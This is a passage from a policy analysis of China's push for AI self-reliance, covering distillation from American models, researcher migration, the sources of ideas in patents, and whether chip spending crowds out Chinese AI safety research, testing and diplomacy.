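The exception is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one to produce similar answers. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the weaker one can also learn how to work through a problem. Distillation usually costs much less than discovering good answers from scratch.

*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, is based on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents. It says Chinese organisations have been finding more sophisticated ways to train domestic models on the output of American ones, partly to make up for the shortage of chips. This practice, called distillation, is not illegal and is common elsewhere too, but American developers generally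 forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models.

A Chinese company that trained its model partly on Claude's answers may need answers from a newer Claude to keep up. This dependence is easy to miss because the company may own the model, run it on Huawei chips and change it whenever it likes, and so appear to meet the standard of "independent and controllable". China can maintain such a model without foreign permission, but it is less certain that China could have made it alone.

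American companies have been making distillation harder. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some users were sending its Claude models huge numbers of requests to extract their reasoning and abilities. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two of the company's countermeasures: it stopped letting users edit the record of a conversation, which had helped some of them draw out the model's reasoning, and it separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. By mid-October, the US government had neither put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it.

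The companies' measures show signs of working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next main model, GLM-5.5, in November but fell behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said the new American limits on rented computing power could push the release into 2027.

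A single anonymous source is weak evidence, and models are often late for ordinary reasons. Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, the same month. It has 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the number planned for GLM-5.5, but the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Such pressure can therefore both slow a Chinese developer and push it towards more efficient methods.

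American developers have a commercial interest in how governments view distillation. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic asked in July for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Stopping distillation would protect the American lead if it explains much of China's progress, but would achieve much less if Chinese engineers would have made most of that progress anyway. Delays like Z.AI's, which have only just begun, are one of the few ways to tell which is the case.

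Losing answers from American models would also worsen the chip shortage. A developer can replace some of those answers by having its own model attempt a problem many times and training it on the successful attempts, but this takes a great deal of computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the restrictions on chips and model answers arriving together in November 2026, which left Chinese developers less able to make up for a shortage of one with the other.

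### Researchers who can leave, and researchers who may not

China has worried for decades about students who go abroad for their doctorates and do not come back. It fears both depending on foreign universities to train its best researchers and losing those researchers to foreign employers.

In *Challenge and Enlightenment of the US “Stargate Project”*, Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences list fierce competition for top AI talent among the main challenges that the project poses to China. They write that Stargate offers researchers good pay, working conditions and career support. But OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced it in January 2025 mainly as a plan to build data centres in the US, so their description fits American recruitment in general better than it fits the project.

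Li and Yang write at length about chip restrictions, lost markets and data security, but they do not explain how China would lose researchers or estimate how many. Their remedies are more specific. They want universities to improve their AI courses and give students more practical work, and companies to help run training centres. They propose a return programme for Chinese experts abroad, with money to start research. Leading foreign researchers would get high salaries and help with housing and their children's schooling.

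The available figures suggest that China's position in AI talent has improved. MERICS cites a finding by MacroPolo, an American think tank, that a quarter of the world's elite AI scientists in 2022 had earned their first degree at a Chinese university. MERICS also says that the share of top researchers working in their home country rose from 11 to 28 percent in three years. In MacroPolo's own data, these percentages are the share of a broader group, roughly the top fifth of AI researchers worldwide, who worked in China. On either reading, China was keeping or attracting many more of them than before.

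Newer data show a similar trend but are less specific to China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in 2025 alone. These figures imply that arrivals in 2024 were still a little over half the 2017 level, so almost half of the total fall came in 2025. The count covers people from every country, and it does not show how many Chinese researchers already in America went home or where those who stayed away went instead.

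A foreign government has less power over talent than over chips. It can deny Chinese students training in its laboratories by refusing them visas. But unlike a chip withheld from export, a researcher whom the United States turns away may still help China by taking a job in Beijing. Visa restrictions can therefore reduce China's dependence on foreign employers and increase its domestic supply of researchers.

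Beijing can also restrict travel to keep talent in China. MERICS mentions reports that some DeepSeek employees faced travel restrictions, and reads these as a sign that the party state might tighten its control over the industry. Such restrictions make it harder for foreign companies to recruit engineers or learn trade secrets from them. They also work against the programme that Li and Yang propose, because Chinese scientists who are thinking of returning will want to know whether they could still attend conferences abroad, and foreign scientists will want to know whether they could leave.

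Limits on travel would also weaken exchanges that have served China well. China produced about 40 percent of the world's highly cited AI papers in 2021, according to CSET figures that MERICS reports. A considerable share had American co-authors, although papers without them accounted for much of China's gain on the United States. Joint research had continued despite the political tension but was no longer growing as it had before 2020.

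### Where the ideas in Chinese patents come from

Researchers also bring ideas, and China might depend on American science even if its scientists stayed at home. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, tested this with 6.7 million Chinese invention patents. Patents often cite earlier research, but Chinese patents tend to cite papers in Chinese and contain few usable citations from before 2010, so Chen and Esposito compared the wording of patents with that of scientific papers.

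They took English translations of each patent's title and abstract and looked for scientific phrases that also appeared in the title or abstract of an earlier paper. This linked 6.4 million of the patents to 38 million papers. They then assigned each paper to the country where its last-named author worked, and divided the credit for each phrase among countries according to their share of the papers. Suppose a battery patent contains the phrase "layered oxide structure", which also appears in ten earlier papers, three from China and two from the United States. China would get 30 percent of the credit for that phrase and the United States 20 percent.

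Chen and Esposito also asked which country had used each phrase first. To find out, they separated old phrases, which had appeared more than ten years before the patent application, from new ones.

| What the share measures | China, 2000 | China, 2025 | US, 2000 | US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that contain the phrases, all patents | 1% | 26% | 32% | 17% |
| Papers that contain the phrases, critical technologies | 2% | 24% | 31% | 18% |
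| First use of new phrases, all patents | 7% | 46% | 21% | 12% |

The critical technologies come from a list the US government uses, and include AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials. By 2025 China's share was higher than America's in both AI and semiconductors, while the United States still led narrowly in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing. The two countries together account for only 42 percent of the matches in critical technologies.

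A shared phrase does not show that an inventor read a particular paper, or needed it. Chinese scientists publish far more than they did in 2000, so a common phrase is now more likely to appear in a Chinese paper, wherever the inventor learned it. The results for new phrases partly avoid this problem because they count only the country where a phrase first appeared. But a new phrase may describe a small refinement as easily as an important discovery. The United States was the source of 41 percent of old phrases in 2025 and China of only 3 percent, and neither share had changed much over time. Chinese inventors still build on a good deal of older American science, which no one can now withhold from them.

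Chen and Esposito checked several other explanations. China still led, by 27 percent to 22, when they counted only papers in prominent journals. Translation did not seem to distort the result much. For inventions patented in both countries, Chinese papers accounted for 23 percent of the phrases in the Chinese version and 21 percent in the American one. Their collection of papers ends in January 2024, so it leaves out the newest research behind the patents of 2025.

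They conclude that restricting China's access to American science is becoming less effective. Their evidence supports this for published ideas, which are hard to withhold anyway, but not for equipment. A patent for a better transistor may draw entirely on papers from Beijing, but the factory that makes the transistor still needs a Dutch lithography machine, and nothing in the patent's wording would show that.

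## Whether self-reliance takes attention and resources from technical safety

As long as Chinese chip factories need Dutch lithography machines, the Chinese government has good reason to spend heavily on domestic replacements. That effort may leave less money and attention for technical safety, the work of making AI systems reliable, understandable, hard to misuse and responsive to human control.

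Economists say that one activity crowds out another when it takes something the other would otherwise have had. This is hard to prove because it depends on what would have happened without the first activity. Suppose a ministry spends 100 million yuan on a chip project. If it would otherwise have given 20 million of that to safety researchers, the project has crowded out 20 million yuan of safety work. If it would have spent all the money on a railway, the project has crowded out none. A large funding gap between chips and safety therefore doesn't prove crowding out by itself. The project may even help safety in the end, if researchers can run their tests on the new chips.

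Safety work needs attention, money, skilled people, computing power and diplomatic effort. Self-reliance could take a lot of one and nothing of another.

### Attention from researchers and officials

Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI has grown quickly during the self-reliance drive. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous half-year and named 11 research groups that had written many of them. In a new edition published in July 2026, Concordia counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, and identified 28 key groups, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

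The monthly number almost quadrupled in two years. Over the same period, the state announced the largest phase of its chip fund, and Xi Jinping told the country to master its own chips and software. If the push for self-reliance had severely reduced attention to safety research, the number should have fallen or stalled. A milder effect is still possible, because the number might have grown even faster without the push.

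The comparison is also rough, because the 2024 figure is a six-month average, the later ones are for single months, and Concordia may have changed what it counts as a safety paper. The figures do not show whether safety's share of all Chinese AI research has grown.

More papers do not always lead to safer models, either. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

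Officials have also paid more attention to safety. The Carnegie Endowment found that in 2025 Beijing kept pursuing self-sufficiency in every layer of AI while it began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. TC260, the standards committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, has since set up a working group on AI safety, which AI Safety in China reads as a sign that the subject is becoming a higher priority. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report on AI agents, which proposes eight new standards, six of which the committee wants to prioritise over the next one to two years. Most of the report covers near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

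Officials who still give little attention to losing control of AI often have reasons unrelated to chips. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk from artificial general intelligence but gave it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Alvin Wang Graylin found at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026 that regulators still concentrated on information security and on whether AI-generated content followed state rules (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). If those regulators had fewer chip problems to think about, they might use the time to check more chatbot answers for political errors.

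Graylin also says local leaders have to deliver jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor who attracts a chip company can show progress on several of these at once, while one who funds tests of whether a model resists shutdown has little to show unless something goes wrong elsewhere. These incentives favour chips over safety, but they would also favour other industries, such as car manufacturing.

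### The chip fund and the research budget

MERICS puts the first phase of the state's main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, at 139 billion yuan (2014 to 2019), the second at 204 billion, and the third, announced in 2024, at 340 billion. The Ministry of Science and Technology (2021) set aside 534 million yuan for that year's call for proposals under its national AI project. The third phase of the fund is about 637 times as large as the call.

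This ratio is a poor measure of whether self-reliance crowds out safety research. The fund invests in companies over many years and has spent much of its money on manufacturing. A chip factory would cost far more than a team of safety researchers even in a country that didn't fear an embargo. The call covered only one year's new research grants, which spanned all of AI and lasted three to five years each. Most applicants also had to raise at least two yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the central government, and applicants for two farming projects had to raise at least four.

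The 21 research tasks in the call make a fairer comparison, because the same ministry chose them for the same budget.

| Main subject | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Chips, systems built on domestic chips, and chip-design software | 6 |
| Medicine, farming, epidemics and emergency supplies | 7 |
| Data security, privacy and defence against attacks on AI | 1 |
| Other theory, software and control systems | 7 |

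The security task covers training a shared model without exposing each participant's data, and detecting poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. The aims of a task on causal reasoning include safety, robustness and explainability. On a generous count, two of the 21 tasks have much to do with technical safety.

The ministry's call included six chip-related tasks and one security task. It also included farming tasks, such as building a system to diagnose at least 30 diseases of poultry and 10 of livestock. If the ministry had dropped a chip task, it might have added another farming task instead of a security one. The security task also served self-reliance, because the ministry required the researchers to support at least four widely used frameworks, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. The call dates from the year before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence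 of what the ministry funds now.

The chip fund's size can even support the conclusion that self-reliance does not crowd out safety funding. One percent of the fund's third phase would be 3.4 billion yuan, more than six times the entire 2021 call. An investment fund could not just give this money out as research grants, but the state could clearly pay for much more safety research without noticeably slowing its chip programme. If safety researchers are short of public money, the more likely reason is that officials have not made their work a priority.

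Independent safety researchers, who work outside universities and companies, have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to choose from, according to Nick Corvino in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by EconoTimes. Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies received gifts worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but the figures do not show how much reached AI safety. A foreign foundation must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. These rules would still restrict independent groups if the state stopped spending on chips.

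### A tenth of the budget for risk

Zhang Yaqin's proposal that AI developers set aside 10 percent of their funds for studying risk would be a simple way to protect safety funding. Yicai reports that Zhang, a former president of Baidu, made the proposal at the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024. Zhang thought the risk was still manageable while most models remained in the virtual world, where they mainly produced errors and false information. He expected the risk to increase rapidly once people connected AI to robots, drones and living things, and once economic, financial and military systems relied on it.

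If AI developers had to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety, that spending would rise whenever the race to catch up increased their budgets. At 10 percent, a developer whose budget grew from 1 billion to 2 billion yuan because the state wanted better domestic models would raise its spending on risk from 100 million to 200 million. The rule would not cover the chip fund, since Zhang was speaking of AI developers, but it would apply to the companies that know their own models best.

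Much would depend on what counts as studying risk. In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a new top-level unit at the company that owns TikTok. The unit reportedly works mostly on finding, generating and cleaning data and checking its quality. Good data can make a model safer, but it also makes the model better at everything else. A company could count such a department toward its 10 percent without changing what it does.

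### Engineers and safety researchers

Self-reliance certainly takes up engineers' time. Graylin counts the work of adapting models to Chinese chips among the main costs of the chip shortage.

Without the extra work on Chinese chips, most of these engineers would probably still not be doing safety research. They work for companies, while 20 of Concordia's 28 key safety groups are at universities. A company would be more likely to ask them to train the next model or make the current one cheaper to run.

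However, some skills are useful for both jobs. Paul Triolo, Graylin's co-author, points out that evaluators can't thoroughly assess a leading model just by typing questions into it. They also need access to the computers it was trained on, versions saved during training, and data on what happens inside the model as it works. The engineers who understand these systems are also the ones a company needs when it moves to a new chip. If the company has only a few of them, it may have to delay an evaluation until the move is finished.

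Pay could have a wider effect if state-backed chip companies draw graduates away from university safety groups by offering more than those groups can. To measure this, researchers would need to know how many people turned down safety posts for chip or model-building jobs. That number may be small simply because there are few safety posts. Corvino adds that commercial safety providers depend on customers willing to pay.

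### Computing power for tests

Safety tests need the same chips that developers use to train models and serve customers. A laboratory with 10,000 chips might use 200 of them for safety tests. If it then lost half its chips, it could cut the tests in proportion, to 100 chips, or keep all 200 and leave 4,800 for everything else. The shortage would make the second choice harder but still possible.

Several people Graylin met in Shanghai argued that American limits on computing power harm safety, because laboratories short of resources have less for testing and are more likely to cut corners. This is plausible, though Graylin does not name them or their employers, and people in Chinese AI have an obvious interest in getting more chips. Graylin also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own, so they might use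 any extra chips for their next models instead of for safety testing.

Even if the complaint is right, it is mainly about American policy. Self-reliance reduces the computing power available for tests only where Beijing limits imports or pushes developers towards weaker domestic chips. It adds to the supply when Chinese factories make chips that developers could not have bought abroad. Blaming American controls for poor testing is therefore an argument for self-reliance, at least in the long run.

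Local subsidies could affect safety work more directly. MERICS reports that provincial governments give start-ups vouchers to buy or rent computing power for training models, typically worth 20 to 50 percent of the cost. Shenzhen, the most generous, offers up to 500 million yuan a year in total, almost as much as the national call of 2021. If a voucher pays half the cost of training but nothing towards safety tests, an hour of computing costs the start-up twice as much for testing as for training. Local governments could remove this bias by letting companies use the vouchers for testing too.

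### Who publishes safety results

Chinese developers publish few safety results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of the models had published safety results specific to that model, and only nine had them by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

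A chip shortage does not explain this silence well. Running a test takes computing power, but publishing an existing result takes almost none. The nine companies also include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have plenty of money and staff.

Several Chinese organisations do test models and report what they find:

- **DeepSeek** paid for an outside evaluation of one of its models, which appeared in November as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests. DeepSeek had no power to change or block the findings, and the two had agreed on the fee in advance, whatever the result.
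- **Alibaba** published a report in 2025 on how it trains its models to behave well, attacks them to find weaknesses and screens their content, according to AI Safety in China.
- **CAICT**, the industry ministry's research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it has invited companies to register for this year's tests. It left the names off most of its 2025 results, so a customer could not use them to choose a safer model.
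- **The Shanghai AI Laboratory**, a government-supported institute, runs OpenCompass, a system that covers hundreds of tests for language models and for models that also handle images.

None of this shows that self-reliance has left testers without work, but DeepSeek's example is recent and other developers may not follow it. If the number in the model's name is its release date, 13 August, customers waited more than three months for the results.

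American developers offer a useful comparison because they can buy the best chips and don't have to adapt to Chinese ones. *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, discusses Concordia's ratings of 47 leading models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It attributes most of the American lead in safety to OpenAI and Anthropic. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI similarly finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards the hardest to break, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then those of Chinese developers.

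So having plenty of chips and no self-reliance drive has not been enough to make the other American developers safe. Commercial priorities and management probably explain much of the gap. The remaining gap between those American companies and Chinese ones could come from the chip shortage, self-reliance, or weaker demand for safety among customers and regulators.

### Diplomatic effort

Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, offers a way to think about the effect on diplomacy. In *超越二元论* (Qi, 2025), an article on competition and cooperation in AI, Qi classifies dangers by how serious they are and how easily people can identify them. The combination shapes how countries deal with each other:

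| | Serious danger | Limited danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to identify** | Countries cooperate to prevent disaster, as when China and the United States agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Countries develop AI together, as in Chinese-German digital factories |
| **Hard to identify** | Countries race and confront each other, as with some military uses of AI | Countries keep their distance, as with AI's use of electricity |

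Cooperation becomes harder when governments disagree about how serious a danger is. If both can identify the danger, the government that considers it minor wants to proceed with cooperation, while the one that considers it serious takes precautions. Qi's example is data protection. A European court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States in 2020, and the two sides agreed on a new one only after the United States had strengthened its protections. If the danger is hard to identify, governments take different precautions and may misread each other's. Qi sees this in the American and Russian positions on autonomous weapons.

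Chinese technical success can make such disagreements worse. Qi notes that DeepSeek's cheap and capable models strengthened the American inclination to compete with China and control its technology. Self-reliance may therefore make an agreement on safety harder to reach, because a model that reduces Chinese fears of dependence may also increase American fears of China.

Chip controls have made China more suspicious of American proposals on AI safety. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) adds that state media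 called it a "Cold War playbook". People who believe that Washington uses chip controls to hold China back can easily believe that a proposal to slow AI development has the same purpose.

Supply also comes first among China's requests to the United States. Graylin most often heard requests to remove Chinese companies from sanctions and export-control lists, and describes access to TSMC's factories as another request. But several people also volunteered support for an international standard for testing AI, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A diplomat can raise both subjects at one meeting, so the priority given to supply does not show that it displaced safety.

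The two governments have agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year break, even as they argue about chips. At their summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Unofficial exchanges have also continued. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October.

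Cai Cuihong has proposed joint model testing in which neither side shares its core technology. The two countries could, for example, agree on a test, run it on their own models and exchange only the scores. Each would have to trust the other's scores or let outsiders check them. Speakers at WAIC made a similar suggestion of shared tests and a common vocabulary for incidents. Their precedent was a 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, which Graylin notes was made by adversaries who expected to remain adversaries. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's new working group, has called for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China.

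Money for technical safety, including such tests, could also improve the prospects for diplomacy. Qi expects some dangers to become easier to identify as technology improves, and thinks this could move countries from racing to limited cooperation.

### How domestic models help safety research

China's ability to build its own models has given it people who can test them. Triolo calls the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most technically capable evaluator of advanced AI, and attributes this to the lab's work training its own large models. Its staff know how changing a model's settings alters its behaviour, and how a model can score well on a test because the questions were in its training data. An institute that only queried other developers' models would find this harder to learn.

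The same arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the laboratory may have to judge its competitors' models. Triolo also finds little public evidence that the laboratory can legally require companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to submit a model before release. Adding skilled engineers would not solve either problem; the government would have to give an independent body the power to demand access.

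The laboratory benefited from training models, regardless of who made the chips. Domestic chips become important for safety research if foreign ones are no longer available. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power makes that more likely for Chinese companies. Triolo reports that Z.AI has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's chips, so some work on large models could continue. But those chips are weaker than the leading ones, so thorough tests would take longer or need more chips.

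### Data that would settle the question

Better records could replace much of this guesswork. The most useful records would cover the same organisations over time, because comparing a chip factory with a safety laboratory cannot show what either would have received without the other.

| Data | What would suggest crowding out |
|---|---|
| Every call for AI research since 2021, with the sum for each task | Safety tasks shrink or disappear in years when chip tasks grow, while other subjects keep their share |
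| Rankings of rejected grant applications | Good safety projects lose to chip projects, more often than to medicine or farming |
| Job histories of AI graduates and engineers | People leave safety posts to build chips or adapt models to them |
| Companies' records of computing time | Testing falls by a larger share than training when a company moves to domestic chips |
| Dates and subjects of official talks | Governments cancel safety meetings because of disputes over chips |

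Companies' computing records would be the most useful evidence, because some Chinese developers are moving to domestic chips sooner than others. Researchers could compare the change in testing at each company after its move with the change over the same months at companies that stayed with Nvidia. If testing fell only at the companies that moved, self-reliance would be a likely cause. If it fell in both groups, researchers would have to look for a shared cause, such as the new American limits or stronger competition.
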